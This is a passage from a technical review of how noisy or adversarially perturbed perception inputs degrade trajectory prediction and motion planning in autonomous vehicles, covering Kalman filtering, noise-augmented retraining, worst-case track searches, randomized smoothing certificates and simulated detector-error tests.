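Sensing noise alone raised minADE by 41%, but this was an increase of only 25 cm, which is small compared with the width of a lane. Ratios can also mislead when comparing metrics. With the strongest noise in the table, minADE was four times its clean value and minFDE was three times. Salehi and colleagues conclude that noise harms the shape of a path more than its end point, but minFDE rose more in metres, by 2.28 m against 1.85 m. The ratio for minADE is higher because its clean error was smaller.

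The final error of the most confident path, which is closer to what a planner would experience, grew by more than 5 m.

The other models also got worse. At σ = 2.0 m, minFDE reached about 5 m for SIMPL and stayed below 4 m for QCNet. Forecast-MAE had the largest errors, and the sixfold increase is the maximum across the five models. In the scenes Salehi and colleagues illustrate, some predicted paths left the road.

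Even for road users that the car's own sensors had detected for more than 90% of the track, strong noise in the received positions came with a 52% rise in minADE. Salehi and colleagues attribute this rise to the few received positions in each track, but sensing noise alone had raised minADE by 41% across the whole dataset, so it may explain much of the rise. The main result doesn't seem to depend on the exact sensor range. In *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), the team's earlier test of DeMo++, the sensors could detect objects up to 200 m away, and minADE at σ = 2.0 m was 2.37 m, close to the 2.46 m in the later test.

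### How a Kalman filter cleans a track

One remedy is to clean the track before the prediction model receives it. A Kalman filter does this by combining its own forecast with each new measurement. Suppose the filter estimates that a car is 90.0 m away and approaching at 15 m/s. A tenth of a second later, it expects the car at 88.5 m, but the new reading is 89.5 m. The filter chooses a value in between:

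new estimate = expected position + K × (reading − expected position)

The gain K depends on how uncertain the expected position and the reading are. For a single position, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance (squared standard deviation) of the expected position and R is the variance of the reading. If they are equally uncertain, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 89.0 m. If the reading is much noisier, K is close to zero and the new estimate stays close to the expected position. P shrinks after each reading and grows again with each forecast. Engineers set the amount of growth to allow for braking and turning.

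Salehi and colleagues assumed in their filter that cars keep a constant velocity and that position errors have a standard deviation of 0.30 m. They chose these settings after trying several, then kept them fixed while the real noise ranged up to 5.0 m. A rough calculation from their settings gives a gain of about 0.5, so the filter gave very noisy readings far too much weight. If the errors are independent from one reading to the next, such a filter reduces noise of 2.0 m only to about 1.2 m. A filter set for 2.0 m noise would reduce it to about 0.5 m, but would correct its forecast more slowly when a car brakes or turns.

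### Retraining worked better than filtering

The other remedy is to leave the noise in the tracks and train the model to handle it. Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++, the least sensitive model, and Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive, on tracks with added noise. They drew σ for the received positions at random between 0.1 and 2.0 m and changed nothing else about the training. The table compares each result with the original model's error on clean tracks.

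| Model and remedy | Error at σ = 2.0 m, within the trained range | Error at σ = 5.0 m, beyond it | minFDE at σ = 5.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo++, filtered | About 2.5 times | About 3 times | 3.0 m |
| DeMo++, retrained | Up to about 1.2 times | Up to about 1.5 times | 1.5 m |
| Forecast-MAE, filtered | About 4 times | About 8 times | 9.8 m |
| Forecast-MAE, retrained | Up to about 1.2 times | Up to about 1.5 times | 1.8 m |

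Salehi and colleagues report in their introduction that the worst result with filtering is a fourfold increase, but their detailed results show that this holds only up to 2.0 m.

The poorly matched noise setting only partly explains why the filter helped less. The filter processes one track at a time and uses no information about the road, whereas a prediction model can learn that a car doesn't switch lanes several times a second. The filter also passed its remaining errors to a model trained only on smooth tracks. A model retrained on filtered tracks might have done better than either remedy alone.

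The test may have been easier for the retrained models because the noise model adds noise to the received positions but not to the speeds and headings that come with them. A model could do well by learning to rely on speed and heading instead of position, but this would stop working if the messages also contained wrong speeds.

Adding noise during training is an old idea. *Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting* (2020) reports that rival models needed white noise in their training tracks to become competitive on real perception output. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) describes a more realistic approach that uses training tracks from a real tracker. A model trained on ground truth did much worse on the tracker's output, and training on that output recovered most of the lost performance. The drawback is that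 the model may learn patterns specific to that tracker.

### Lane changes are harder to predict from noisy tracks

An average over all road users can hide which predictions degrade most. Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, tested a model that predicts whether each vehicle on a motorway will keep its lane, move left or move right. They added Gaussian noise to speeds, accelerations, positions and gaps, using the same numerical value of σ for each quantity in its own unit. Their F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 100%, combines the share of predicted manoeuvres that happened with the share of actual manoeuvres that the model predicted.

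| σ | Keeping lane | Changing left | Changing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| 0.10 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.50 | 76.3% | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Going from no noise to the strongest noise lowered the score by 17 percentage points for lane keeping and by 24 to 25 points for lane changes. Asamoah and colleagues explain that a lane change begins with subtle sideways movements, which noise easily distorts. An error of 0.5 m/s is trivial next to a car's forward speed of 25 m/s but can be as large as its sideways speed at the start of a lane change.

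At the strongest noise, the model missed about a third of real lane changes to the right, and about 42% of the ones it predicted did not happen. A planner that relied on these predictions could fail to brake for one car moving into its lane and brake needlessly for another. The model always received the correct lane for each vehicle, which made the test easier. Under noise, the test measured only whether the model predicted the correct type of manoeuvre, not how accurately it predicted the path.

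### Harsher faults in an earlier benchmark

In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) tested prediction models on faults they had encountered when running such models in a real vehicle. They altered data from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset by removing the road map, keeping only the latest observation of each track, or rotating the road user's latest heading by 90°. The table gives minADE over eight seconds. LSTM is a network that processes a track step by step, while MotionCNN and MultiPath++ also use information about the road and other road users.

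| Model | Original data | No road map | One observation | Heading off by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 m | 8.83 m | 8.83 m | 8.83 m |
| LSTM | 5.16 m | 5.16 m | 9.44 m | 23.45 m |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 m | 2.93 m | 3.96 m | 18.74 m |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 m | 2.30 m | 2.49 m | 20.70 m |
| MultiPath++, retrained on the same fault | 1.28 to 1.56 m | 1.81 m | 2.40 m | 1.31 m |

The heading fault raised the error of MultiPath++ by 1,444.8%. Like many prediction models, MultiPath++ first rotates the scene so that the road user faces a standard direction. A wrong heading therefore rotates the entire scene incorrectly, including the road. The constant-velocity model, which doesn't use the heading, beat every learned model in this test.

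After training on similar faults, the largest remaining increase was 87.5%, for MultiPath++ with a single observation. That increase had been 85.8% before retraining; the 1,444.8% figure belongs to a different fault. Retraining almost eliminated the heading problem because the model could learn to undo a rotation, but it could not learn to recover past movement that was missing from the data. The heading result is also limited, since the rotation was always exactly 90° and a model could learn to reverse that one angle.

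In many individual cases, predictions improved when the researchers degraded the inputs. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned the true relationships between the parts of a scene. One improved case is weak evidence, since a model without the road map will sometimes be right by luck, for example when a driver in a turning lane goes straight on. The retraining results are stronger evidence. When the researchers also trained MultiPath++ on tracks with a single observation, its error on intact data fell from 1.34 to 1.28 m, so the original model had probably relied too much on some details of past movement. Testers can't assume that better input always gives a better prediction, or that a model that handles a severe fault will handle a mild one.

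### Errors that last, and tracks that break

Salehi and colleagues describe the noise in received positions as a simple Gaussian, with no link between one moment and the next. If the errors are independent, σ = 2.0 m makes a car appear to jump by nearly 3 m between readings a tenth of a second apart, a speed error of about 28 m/s. No car moves like this, so a model trained on smooth tracks does badly. But independent errors are easy to average out. For a car at constant speed, a straight line fitted to 50 such readings gives the speed to within about 0.2 m/s.

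Real tracking errors tend to persist. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, attribute this partly to the filters inside trackers, which carry errors over from one estimate to the next. They train pedestrian prediction models with noise in which each error keeps part of the previous one. If 95% of an error carries over every tenth of a second, for example, about 60% of it remains after one second.

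In the extreme case, the error is a constant bias, with a position 2 m off for the whole five seconds. The track then looks smooth and gives the right speed, but the predicted path is likely to be about 2 m off as well. Tests with independent noise may therefore exaggerate both the harm to a model not trained on noise and how much retraining can repair.

Gaussian noise also never deletes a road user or assigns one car's history to another. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiMAP* that most trackers score below 72% on IDF1, a measure of how consistently they keep identities, while nearly all prediction models assume reliable tracks. Their model searches earlier detections for each road user's likely history without using identities. When no identities were available, its final error on Argoverse 2 was 11% lower than that of a version of QCNet adapted to the same conditions. Salehi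 and colleagues leave out such failures, as well as late and lost radio messages. Random noise is also unlikely to produce the combination of small errors that would mislead a model most, and finding that combination takes a deliberate search.

All these experiments are open-loop tests, so they can't show whether prediction errors would have changed how a self-driving car drove. For example, a self-driving car waiting at a side road might use DeMo++ to predict the path of a car approaching at 15 m/s, with the 3.4 m final error the model averaged under strong noise. If the error lies along the road, the approaching car arrives only about 0.2 seconds earlier or later than predicted. If the error is sideways, the predicted path may end in the next lane, and the self-driving car might pull out in front of the approaching car.

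## Worst-case changes to observed motion, and randomized smoothing

A prediction model can cope with thousands of random errors and still fail on one particular combination of small ones. Researchers use adversarial tests to search for the small change to a track that makes the prediction as wrong as possible. In 2022, changes found this way more than doubled average prediction errors while moving each observed position by no more than 1 m. Randomized smoothing, which combines predictions from many noisy copies of a track, has since reduced the errors caused by such changes in several experiments. It can also provide a mathematical guarantee, but this usually covers only very small changes and applies to the prediction, not the car's safety.

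### Searching for the worst track

In the notation used earlier, a model M turns an observed track X into a prediction M(X). Let Y be the path the road user really takes and δ a change to the observed track. The worst-case question is then a constrained maximization:

maximize over δ: error(M(X + δ), Y)

subject to: no position moves by more than d, and X + δ is a track that a real vehicle could drive

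A simple model shows why worst-case changes can be so much more harmful than random noise. The model fits a straight line to 50 positions recorded over 4.9 seconds and extends it 6 seconds ahead. Independent sideways errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m mostly cancel out, typically shifting the predicted end point by about 0.17 m. If the errors instead drift steadily from 0.2 m on one side to 0.2 m on the other, the line tilts and the end point shifts by 0.7 m. A neural network can be sensitive to many other patterns, most of which people would not think to try by hand. The search finds them by repeatedly adjusting the track in whichever direction increases the prediction error and then scaling the change back until it meets the constraints.

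Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran this search on three models and three datasets of recorded traffic, using 100 scenes from each dataset. They set d to 1 m because a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane can shift that far without leaving it. They kept speed, acceleration and its rate of change within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the average displacement error rose by 167% and the final displacement error by 150%.

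They also counted how often the prediction moved more than 1.85 m in the search's target direction. That is half the width of a lane, enough to put the end of the predicted path in a different lane. The table gives their results for one of the datasets, Apolloscape, which covers city traffic.

| Largest change to a position | Predictions the search had to spoil | Increase in average error | Shifts of more than half a lane |
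|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | One | 239% | 54% |
| 0.2 m | One | 86% | 27% |
| 1 m | All those made over 3 seconds | 142% | 22% |

Even changes of 0.2 m, well within the range of ordinary perception errors, nearly doubled the average error. The last row is more reassuring, because a single track has to keep misleading the model as new positions arrive, which is harder than misleading it once.

In one case, a car was driving straight ahead next to the self-driving car, and its predicted path was off by 0.18 m to the side. After the search changed the other car's observed positions by up to 0.5 m, the predicted path was off by 1.27 m on average and crossed the self-driving car's path. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the self-driving car would have braked at 12 m/s² for a lane change that was not happening. Braking that hard could easily cause a rear-end collision.

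A model's accuracy on ordinary tracks did not reliably predict its worst-case accuracy. Trajectron++ was the most accurate model on all three datasets, but on two of them a simpler model did better when the search altered the tracks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the simpler model relies mostly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones hardly affect it. Giving Trajectron++ a road map also made it more robust, because the search can't change the map.

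### When a changed track should change the prediction

The maximization above keeps the future path Y fixed while changing the observed track. This is questionable, because a car that drove the changed track might be unable to follow Y afterwards. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, give the example of a car that is about to turn left. The search may alter its past so much that the left turn becomes physically impossible. If the model then predicts that the car will not turn left, the test counts an error even though the model is right.

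Their solution is to change the past and future paths together. They convert the track into the acceleration and steering that would produce it, alter those, and limit how far the future path may move. The vehicle can still carry out its original manoeuvre, so a prediction that misses it is a real error.

Models still did badly under this stricter test. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing prediction models, applied it to models trained on traffic at German roundabouts. With changes of up to 1 m, errors rose more than six- to sevenfold for AutoBot and Wayformer, but only by about 34% for a third model, ADAPT. AutoBot and Wayformer also did almost as badly on tracks that the search had tailored to other models as on tracks tailored to them, while ADAPT was hardly affected. The models may therefore share weaknesses that come from their training data or the task itself.

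In one junction test in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a one-step search raised a model's average prediction error about twentyfold. Many of the resulting paths were smooth and physically possible but left the lane or overshot the exit of the turn. A plausibility check based only on speed and curvature would not reject them.

### Training on the worst tracks

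The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which adds worst-case tracks to the training data. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) combined it with other changes to the data, which improved performance on worst-case tracks by 46% but worsened it by 3% on ordinary ones. When they connected the model to a planner, there were also significantly fewer severe accidents. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) had shown that worst-case tracks could lead a simulated car to leave the road or hit another vehicle.

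Remedies that needed less computation were less effective. Zhang and colleagues trained models on randomly altered tracks and also smoothed the tracks, which cut worst-case errors by 26% but raised errors on normal tracks by 11%. They also tried smoothing only suspicious tracks, which they detected by their unsteady acceleration. The detector caught 88% of the worst-case tracks but also flagged 27% of normal ones, because real drivers sometimes accelerate unsteadily too.

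All these figures measure resistance to known searches. A better search may find a harmful track where these found none, and many defences in other fields of machine learning that looked strong have failed in this way. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can move the output beyond a stated limit, whatever search is used.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing can provide such a proof without retraining the model or analysing its internal workings. It has four steps:

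1. Take the observed track and make many copies of it.
2. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of every copy.
3. Run the prediction model on each copy.
4. Combine the predictions, for example by taking the mean or the median of each predicted coordinate.

The proof relies on the large overlap between the noisy copies of the original track and those of a slightly changed one. Because of this overlap, the model receives nearly the same mixture of inputs for both tracks, so the combined prediction can't change abruptly, even if the model's individual predictions do.

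Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, worked out the bound for the median, originally to protect software that detects objects in images. Let e be the size of the change, Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and q(p) the value below which a share p of the predictions from the unchanged track fall. Then:

q(Φ(−e/s)) ≤ smoothed prediction for the changed track ≤ q(Φ(e/s))

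With s = 0.2 m and e = 0.1 m, e/s is 0.5. Φ(−0.5) is 0.31 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so the smoothed prediction stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original samples. Suppose the samples are predicted sideways positions, and the 69th percentile is 0.3 m to the right of the median. A change of 0.1 m can reduce the share of samples at or to the left of that point from 69% to 50% at worst, so the new median can't be more than 0.3 m to the right of the original one. The same argument gives the limit on the left.

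The bound is useful in a car because it works in both directions. The car has only the observed track, but if the true track differs from it by at most e, the percentiles computed from the observed track also bound what the smoothed model would have predicted from the true track.

The mean gives a weaker bound than the median because a single extreme prediction can shift the mean a lot, while a few extreme values hardly change the median. The proof for the mean requires a known limit on how far apart predictions can be, and paths on an open road have no natural limit.

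The percentiles are estimated from samples. With 100 samples, the 69th smallest value could easily be the true 64th or 74th percentile. Chiang and colleagues therefore choose values slightly further from the median, so that the bound holds with a stated confidence.

### Why ten centimetres can be too much

In the bound, e is the total change across all coordinates, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A track of 20 positions has 40 coordinates, so if each is off by 0.1 m, e is 0.1 × √40 = 0.63 m. With s = 0.2 m, e/s is now 3.2, and the bound runs from roughly the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile. The smoothed prediction could be almost anywhere in the range of predictions from the noisy copies, so the bound gives a planner very little information.

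More noise would bring the two percentiles closer to the median again. Getting back to the 31st and 69th would require an s of about 1.3 m, but noise that large hides most of the information in a track about a road user's intentions. The predictions would spread out, and the distance between the values at the two percentiles might not shrink at all.

In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) applied the median bound to pedestrians, allowing a total change of 0.1 m. Their tracks have nine positions, so if the change is spread evenly, each of the 18 coordinates can change by only 2.4 cm. A track of six positions that each move by the full 1 m allowed in the 2022 tests has a total change of 2.4 m, 24 times as large.

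Processing the 100 noisy copies took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, and the smallest noise raised the final error on clean data by 1 to 6%. However, the guarantees were loose. The EqMotion model's final error averaged 1.14 m after smoothing, but was guaranteed only to stay below 2.07 m on average. The predicted path collided with a neighbouring pedestrian in 10.6% of cases, while a neighbour was within the certified bounds in 57%. A planner that treated the whole region as occupied would often stop unnecessarily.

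### Smoothing at roundabouts and left turns

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on cars instead of pedestrians and measured its effect without computing a certificate. They used two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two situations: a car entering a German roundabout in front of the self-driving car, and a car turning left across its path in a driving simulator.

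Each smoothed prediction was the average of the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the observed motion. The noise was added either directly to the positions or to the acceleration and steering that produce them. The second method keeps the noisy tracks drivable. The table gives each model's average displacement error without smoothing and with a noise setting that reduced worst-case errors in both situations. The noise in these settings corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25 m in position.

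| Model and situation | Noise added to | Unchanged tracks | Changes up to 0.25 m | Changes up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | No smoothing | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 6.34 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Positions | 0.34 m | 1.41 m | 2.71 m |
| Trajectron++, left turns | No smoothing | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 2.06 m |
| Trajectron++, left turns | Positions | 0.47 m | 0.64 m | 2.02 m |
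| ADAPT, roundabouts | No smoothing | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.75 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Acceleration and steering | 0.49 m | 0.54 m | 0.57 m |
| ADAPT, left turns | No smoothing | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.95 m |
| ADAPT, left turns | Acceleration and steering | 1.16 m | 1.51 m | 1.43 m |

Smoothing helped most where the original model was most fragile. For Trajectron++ at roundabouts, it cut the worst-case error by more than half but nearly tripled the error on unchanged tracks. Schumann and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal at most, but this case is an exception. For the same model on left turns, smoothing made almost no difference. ADAPT became more robust in both situations without losing accuracy on unchanged tracks. Its results on left turns also suggest that it is inherently less robust than the *STEP* experiments implied, since without smoothing, worst-case changes raised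 its error there by a factor of two and a half.

The wrong kind of noise can make predictions much worse. With the strongest noise in acceleration and steering, Trajectron++'s error at roundabouts under changes of up to 0.25 m rose from 4.99 to 10.6 m. Training the model on noisy tracks removed this problem and gave the best worst-case results at roundabouts, consistent with the earlier results for retraining.

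Schumann and colleagues do not state whether the search targeted the smoothed model or the original one. If it targeted the original, the smoothed model was tested only on tracks tailored to the original, and a search aimed at the smoothed model might do more damage. The search in the 2022 study did take each defence into account.

### A certified radius for pedestrian predictions

One can set a limit on the prediction error and compute how much the observed motion can change before the error exceeds that limit. This amount is called the certified radius. The alternative is to fix the size of the change and compute how far the prediction can move. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the certified radius for four pedestrian models.

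They add noise to the track many times and count how often the prediction stays within 2 m of the true path on average. From this count they derive p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability of staying within the limit. If p is above one half, the certified radius is:

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With s = 0.4 m and p = 98%, for instance, R is 0.4 × 2.05 = 0.82 m. For any change smaller than that, at least half of the noisy copies would still give an acceptable prediction.

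The main experiment used 10,000 noisy copies for each of 500 cases. The number of copies limits p. Even if all 10,000 copies pass, they can't prove a probability of 100%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.2 times s. In a smaller test with 1,000 copies and s = 0.3 m, two models reached a radius of 0.73 m, the highest value that test could produce. Spread evenly over the 16 coordinates of a pedestrian's own track, that is 18 cm per coordinate, far more than the 2.4 cm in the earlier pedestrian study.

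The effect on clean data depended on the model. At the strongest noise, 1.0 m, Trajectron++'s average error fell from 0.29 to 0.26 m, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 to 0.59 m. These figures count only the best of 20 predicted paths, so they have the same weakness as minADE. In the smaller test, Zhang and colleagues also required almost all predicted paths to stay within the limit. MemoNet and one other model then got no certificate at 2 m for the pedestrian in that test.

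TrajRS compares each prediction with the path the pedestrian actually took, so it can check a model on recorded data but can't assess whether a prediction is reliable while the car is driving. The 2 m limit is also generous, because a pedestrian 2 m from the predicted position may be standing in the lane instead of on the pavement.

### The average of a left turn and a right turn

At a T-junction, a model may predict that the car ahead is equally likely to turn left or right. If half of the noisy copies lead to a path ending 20 m to the left and half to one ending 20 m to the right, the average path ends straight ahead, where there is no road. A planner that relied on this average would not prepare for either turn.

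The median can instead hide a possible maneuver. If 60% of the copies lead to a left turn and the rest to a right turn, the median end point lies on the left. The planner then receives a realistic path but no warning that the car may turn right.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the predictions into groups before combining them, with left turns in one group and right turns in another. Within each group, the method discards the most extreme values and averages the rest. If 60% of the noisy copies fall in the left-turn group and 40% in the right-turn group, the result is a left turn with 60% probability and a right turn with 40%.

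The test used 200 recorded left-turn situations from the driving simulator, in which a driver could either turn in front of an oncoming self-driving car or wait. The self-driving car continued only if the smoothed model gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. That decision counted as risky if the driver turned. Clustered smoothing led to risky decisions in 2.5% of the situations, ordinary averaging in 7.5%, and averaging that removed extreme values without clustering in 16.5%. The last method did worst probably because it discards the less likely manoeuvre as extreme.

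This is good evidence that collapsing two manoeuvres into one makes a planner overconfident, but weaker evidence about robustness, because the tracks were ordinary recordings without worst-case changes. The comparison also covers only smoothing methods, so it can't show whether the original model would have done better or worse. Some of the improvement comes from extra caution, since the car goes less often and so takes fewer risks.

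In a second comparison, clustered smoothing stayed closer to the original model's spread of predictions than averaging with extreme values removed. Its Wasserstein distance from the original predictions, which measures how far one set of predictions has to move to match another, was 27% lower. This figure compares the smoothed predictions with the original model's predictions, not with what drivers did. The 90% reduction in collisions mentioned in the paper's abstract comes from a simulated drone.

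Clustered smoothing also has a certificate, which gives a minimum probability that the output will fall inside a set of boxes, one around each group, for every change up to a given size. The drone experiment used 30 noisy copies to smooth each output and another 4,000 to certify it. The bound can get weaker as the number of groups grows, so it may be least informative at complicated junctions, where drivers have the most options.

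### A stable prediction can be wrong

The median certificate guarantees only that a prediction won't change much, not that it is right. A model that expected every road user to stand still would get a perfect certificate, because no change to the track would affect its output. Similarly, if the Waymo cars in Phoenix had used a certified model to predict the towed pickup's path, the certificate might only have shown that they would make the same mistake if they saw the pickup from a slightly different angle.

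Comparing the certified region with the true path, as both pedestrian studies did, partly closes this gap, but only for recorded cases. Another technique, conformal prediction, builds regions that contain the true path with a chosen probability. Bahari and colleagues point out that this guarantee depends on errors on the road resembling those in the calibration data, whereas the smoothing bound holds for any error within its radius.

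A car can still be unsafe when its prediction is correct and certified. Each certificate covers only one prediction, but a car makes new predictions throughout a manoeuvre. The certificates also assume that the software has detected the road user, and they don't cover what the planner does with the prediction or how the car carries out the plan.

### Do such rare errors matter?

Ordinary perception errors are very unlikely to produce exactly the worst-case track, which is one combination among an enormous number. A planner that updates its plan many times a second may also recover from a single bad prediction before the car has moved noticeably. Large sustained errors were less common. When the search had to mislead a model for three seconds, the share of shifts larger than half a lane fell from 54% to 22%.

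Zhang and colleagues reply that a small fraction of normal tracks have the same unsteady acceleration and can't be told apart from the ones the search produced. They see the search as a way to find the worst realistic cases. Bahari and colleagues give an example in which the output of an ordinary detector and tracker, without any search, moved a prediction far from the one based on the correct track. A car that predicts the paths of 20 road users ten times a second makes 200 predictions a second, so even an error that affects one prediction in a million would occur about every 83 minutes.

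The disagreement is partly about how much accuracy to give up for protection. In the roundabout experiment, smoothing increased Trajectron++'s error by 0.22 m on unchanged tracks and reduced it by 3.58 m on tracks with worst-case changes of up to 0.25 m. It would therefore lower the average error only if at least 6% of tracks had such changes, which is implausible on a normal road. But an extra 0.22 m rarely alters a driving decision, while an error of 5 m can put a car in the wrong lane. If errors are weighted by the harm they could do, protection against the rare large ones may well be worthwhile. The searches can't settle this, because they measure how bad a prediction can get without estimating how often that happens.

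## Planners tested with simulated detector errors

Researchers test whether perception errors change how a car drives by giving its planner faulty scenes, usually generated with a perception error model. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) searched for small, plausible errors and raised a learned planner's collision rate from 3.4% to 6.2%. It is less clear whether a more accurate detector makes a car drive better. One planner succeeded more often with a detector's faulty output than with the true positions of other road users.

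### From random noise to errors that depend on the scene

The simplest error model adds Gaussian noise to each true position, much like the noise in the prediction experiments. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested the driving software Apollo with this kind of noise in a simulator. In one test, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 12% of the pedestrian's distance and 1.5° in direction, which for someone 30 m away is 3.6 m along the line of sight and 0.8 m across it. The size of the noise had little effect on how much room the car left. In another test, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road and Apollo failed even without noise, so more accurate perception would not have helped.

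Real detectors make more structured errors. They do worse on distant and partly hidden objects, and a camera-based detector may report one car twice, at two distances along the same line of sight. In 2020, Wong and colleagues used a neural network to imitate lidar detectors, including the false objects they report. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that this network gives only one output for each scene, so a tester can't sample different errors for the same scene. The model in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) samples random errors, but it treats each object separately and never adds false ones.

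### How EMPERROR imitates a detector

EMPERROR can draw many different faulty scenes from one true scene, with errors that fit the scene as a whole. Hanselmann and colleagues first ran a real detector on recorded camera images and stored the boxes it reported next to the true ones. The recordings came from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each. Training on these pairs involves three networks:

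1. An encoder receives the true scene, a map and the detector's boxes, and compresses the detector's errors into a code of 32 numbers for each object.
2. A decoder receives the true scene, the map and the codes, and tries to reproduce the detector's boxes.
3. A second encoder receives only the true scene and the map, and estimates which codes are likely in that scene. For each number in a code, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.

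After training, the tester no longer needs the images or the detector. The second encoder supplies likely codes, and the decoder turns them into a faulty scene. Depending on the codes, a truck might appear 2 m too far away or be missing. The model also has 128 spare slots for objects that don't exist. When Hanselmann and colleagues removed these slots, the mismatch between the model's position errors and the real detector's roughly doubled.

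EMPERROR imitated three camera-based detectors: DETR3D, which uses images from a single moment, and BEVFormer and StreamPETR, which also use earlier images. It matched the detectors' precision (the share of reported objects that exist) 15 to 32% more closely than the best simpler model, but it was no better at imitating heading errors.

### Searching for errors that cause a collision

The planner in this test was a neural network trained to copy human drivers. It receives the detected boxes, a map, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left", and outputs a path for the next 3 seconds. Hanselmann and colleagues trained a separate version on each detector's real output, so each version's training data included that detector's usual mistakes.

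The search starts from the most likely codes and adjusts them step by step. If z stands for all the codes in a scene and p(z) for their likelihood, the task is:

maximize over z: −(smallest distance between the planned path and any true object) + λ log p(z)

subject to: each number in z stays within κσ of its mean

The first term draws the planned path towards another road user. The second, with λ = 0.1, favours codes that are likely in that scene. The program makes up to 100 adjustments and checks after each one whether the planned path hits a true object. It makes up to five attempts per scene, each aimed at a different road user. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision.

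| Detector | Real detections | Most likely simulated errors | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The largest relative increase in collision rate was 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20% for BEVFormer. The search therefore added collisions in fewer than 3 scenes out of 100, and even with the widest limit it found none in about 94% of scenes. The harmful errors mostly affected the car's speed. In stationary traffic, for example, they could make the planner accelerate or brake suddenly. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner is biased towards driving straight ahead, which is common in driving data.

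This planner was weak even with ordinary detections, when more than 3% of its 3-second plans led to a collision. The study doesn't give the collision rate with ground truth, so it isn't clear how many of those collisions came from perception errors. The test was also open-loop, so the car couldn't recover by replanning.

### Nearly perfect detections that cause a crash

Two years earlier, Sadeghi and colleagues searched for the most accurate detections that would still cause a crash. They first removed one vehicle from the planner's input for an entire run. If this caused a collision, they shortened the period of missed detections until it was barely long enough to cause one. A random search then restored some of the missing detections with small position and heading errors, keeping a change only if the detections scored higher and the car still crashed.

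In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the search cut the number of missed detections from 48 to one, and the average position error in the remaining detections was only 6 to 12 cm. Most of the harmful sequences scored higher than 99% of the real output of BEVFusion, the detector in the test. Following another car in the same lane was harder to disrupt, and the search left at least 63 missed detections.

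Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system beforehand so that 100 random draws from their error model caused no collisions in any scenario. However, 100 draws without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Does a simulated error represent a real one?

The individual errors in both studies look ordinary. The errors that caused collisions in EMPERROR were no larger than DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings. Sadeghi and colleagues' sequences were more likely under their error model than at least 95% of real sequences.

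An event with a high likelihood can still be rare. A height of exactly 170.00 cm may be the most likely single value in a population, but hardly anyone is exactly that tall. How often a planner fails depends on how large the region of harmful errors is, and these regions seem to be small. When Sadeghi and colleagues changed their sequences at random, the share that caused a crash fell quickly as the changes grew. They conclude that they can't show whether the total probability of such failures is too high or acceptably low.

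EMPERROR's limits also allow unlikely errors. A normally distributed number falls at least three standard deviations from its mean only about once in 370 draws, and the search may push many numbers that far at once, although the likelihood term discourages this. EMPERROR compares the errors it finds with the most likely errors instead of random draws, so the comparison doesn't show how often random errors would make the planner fail.

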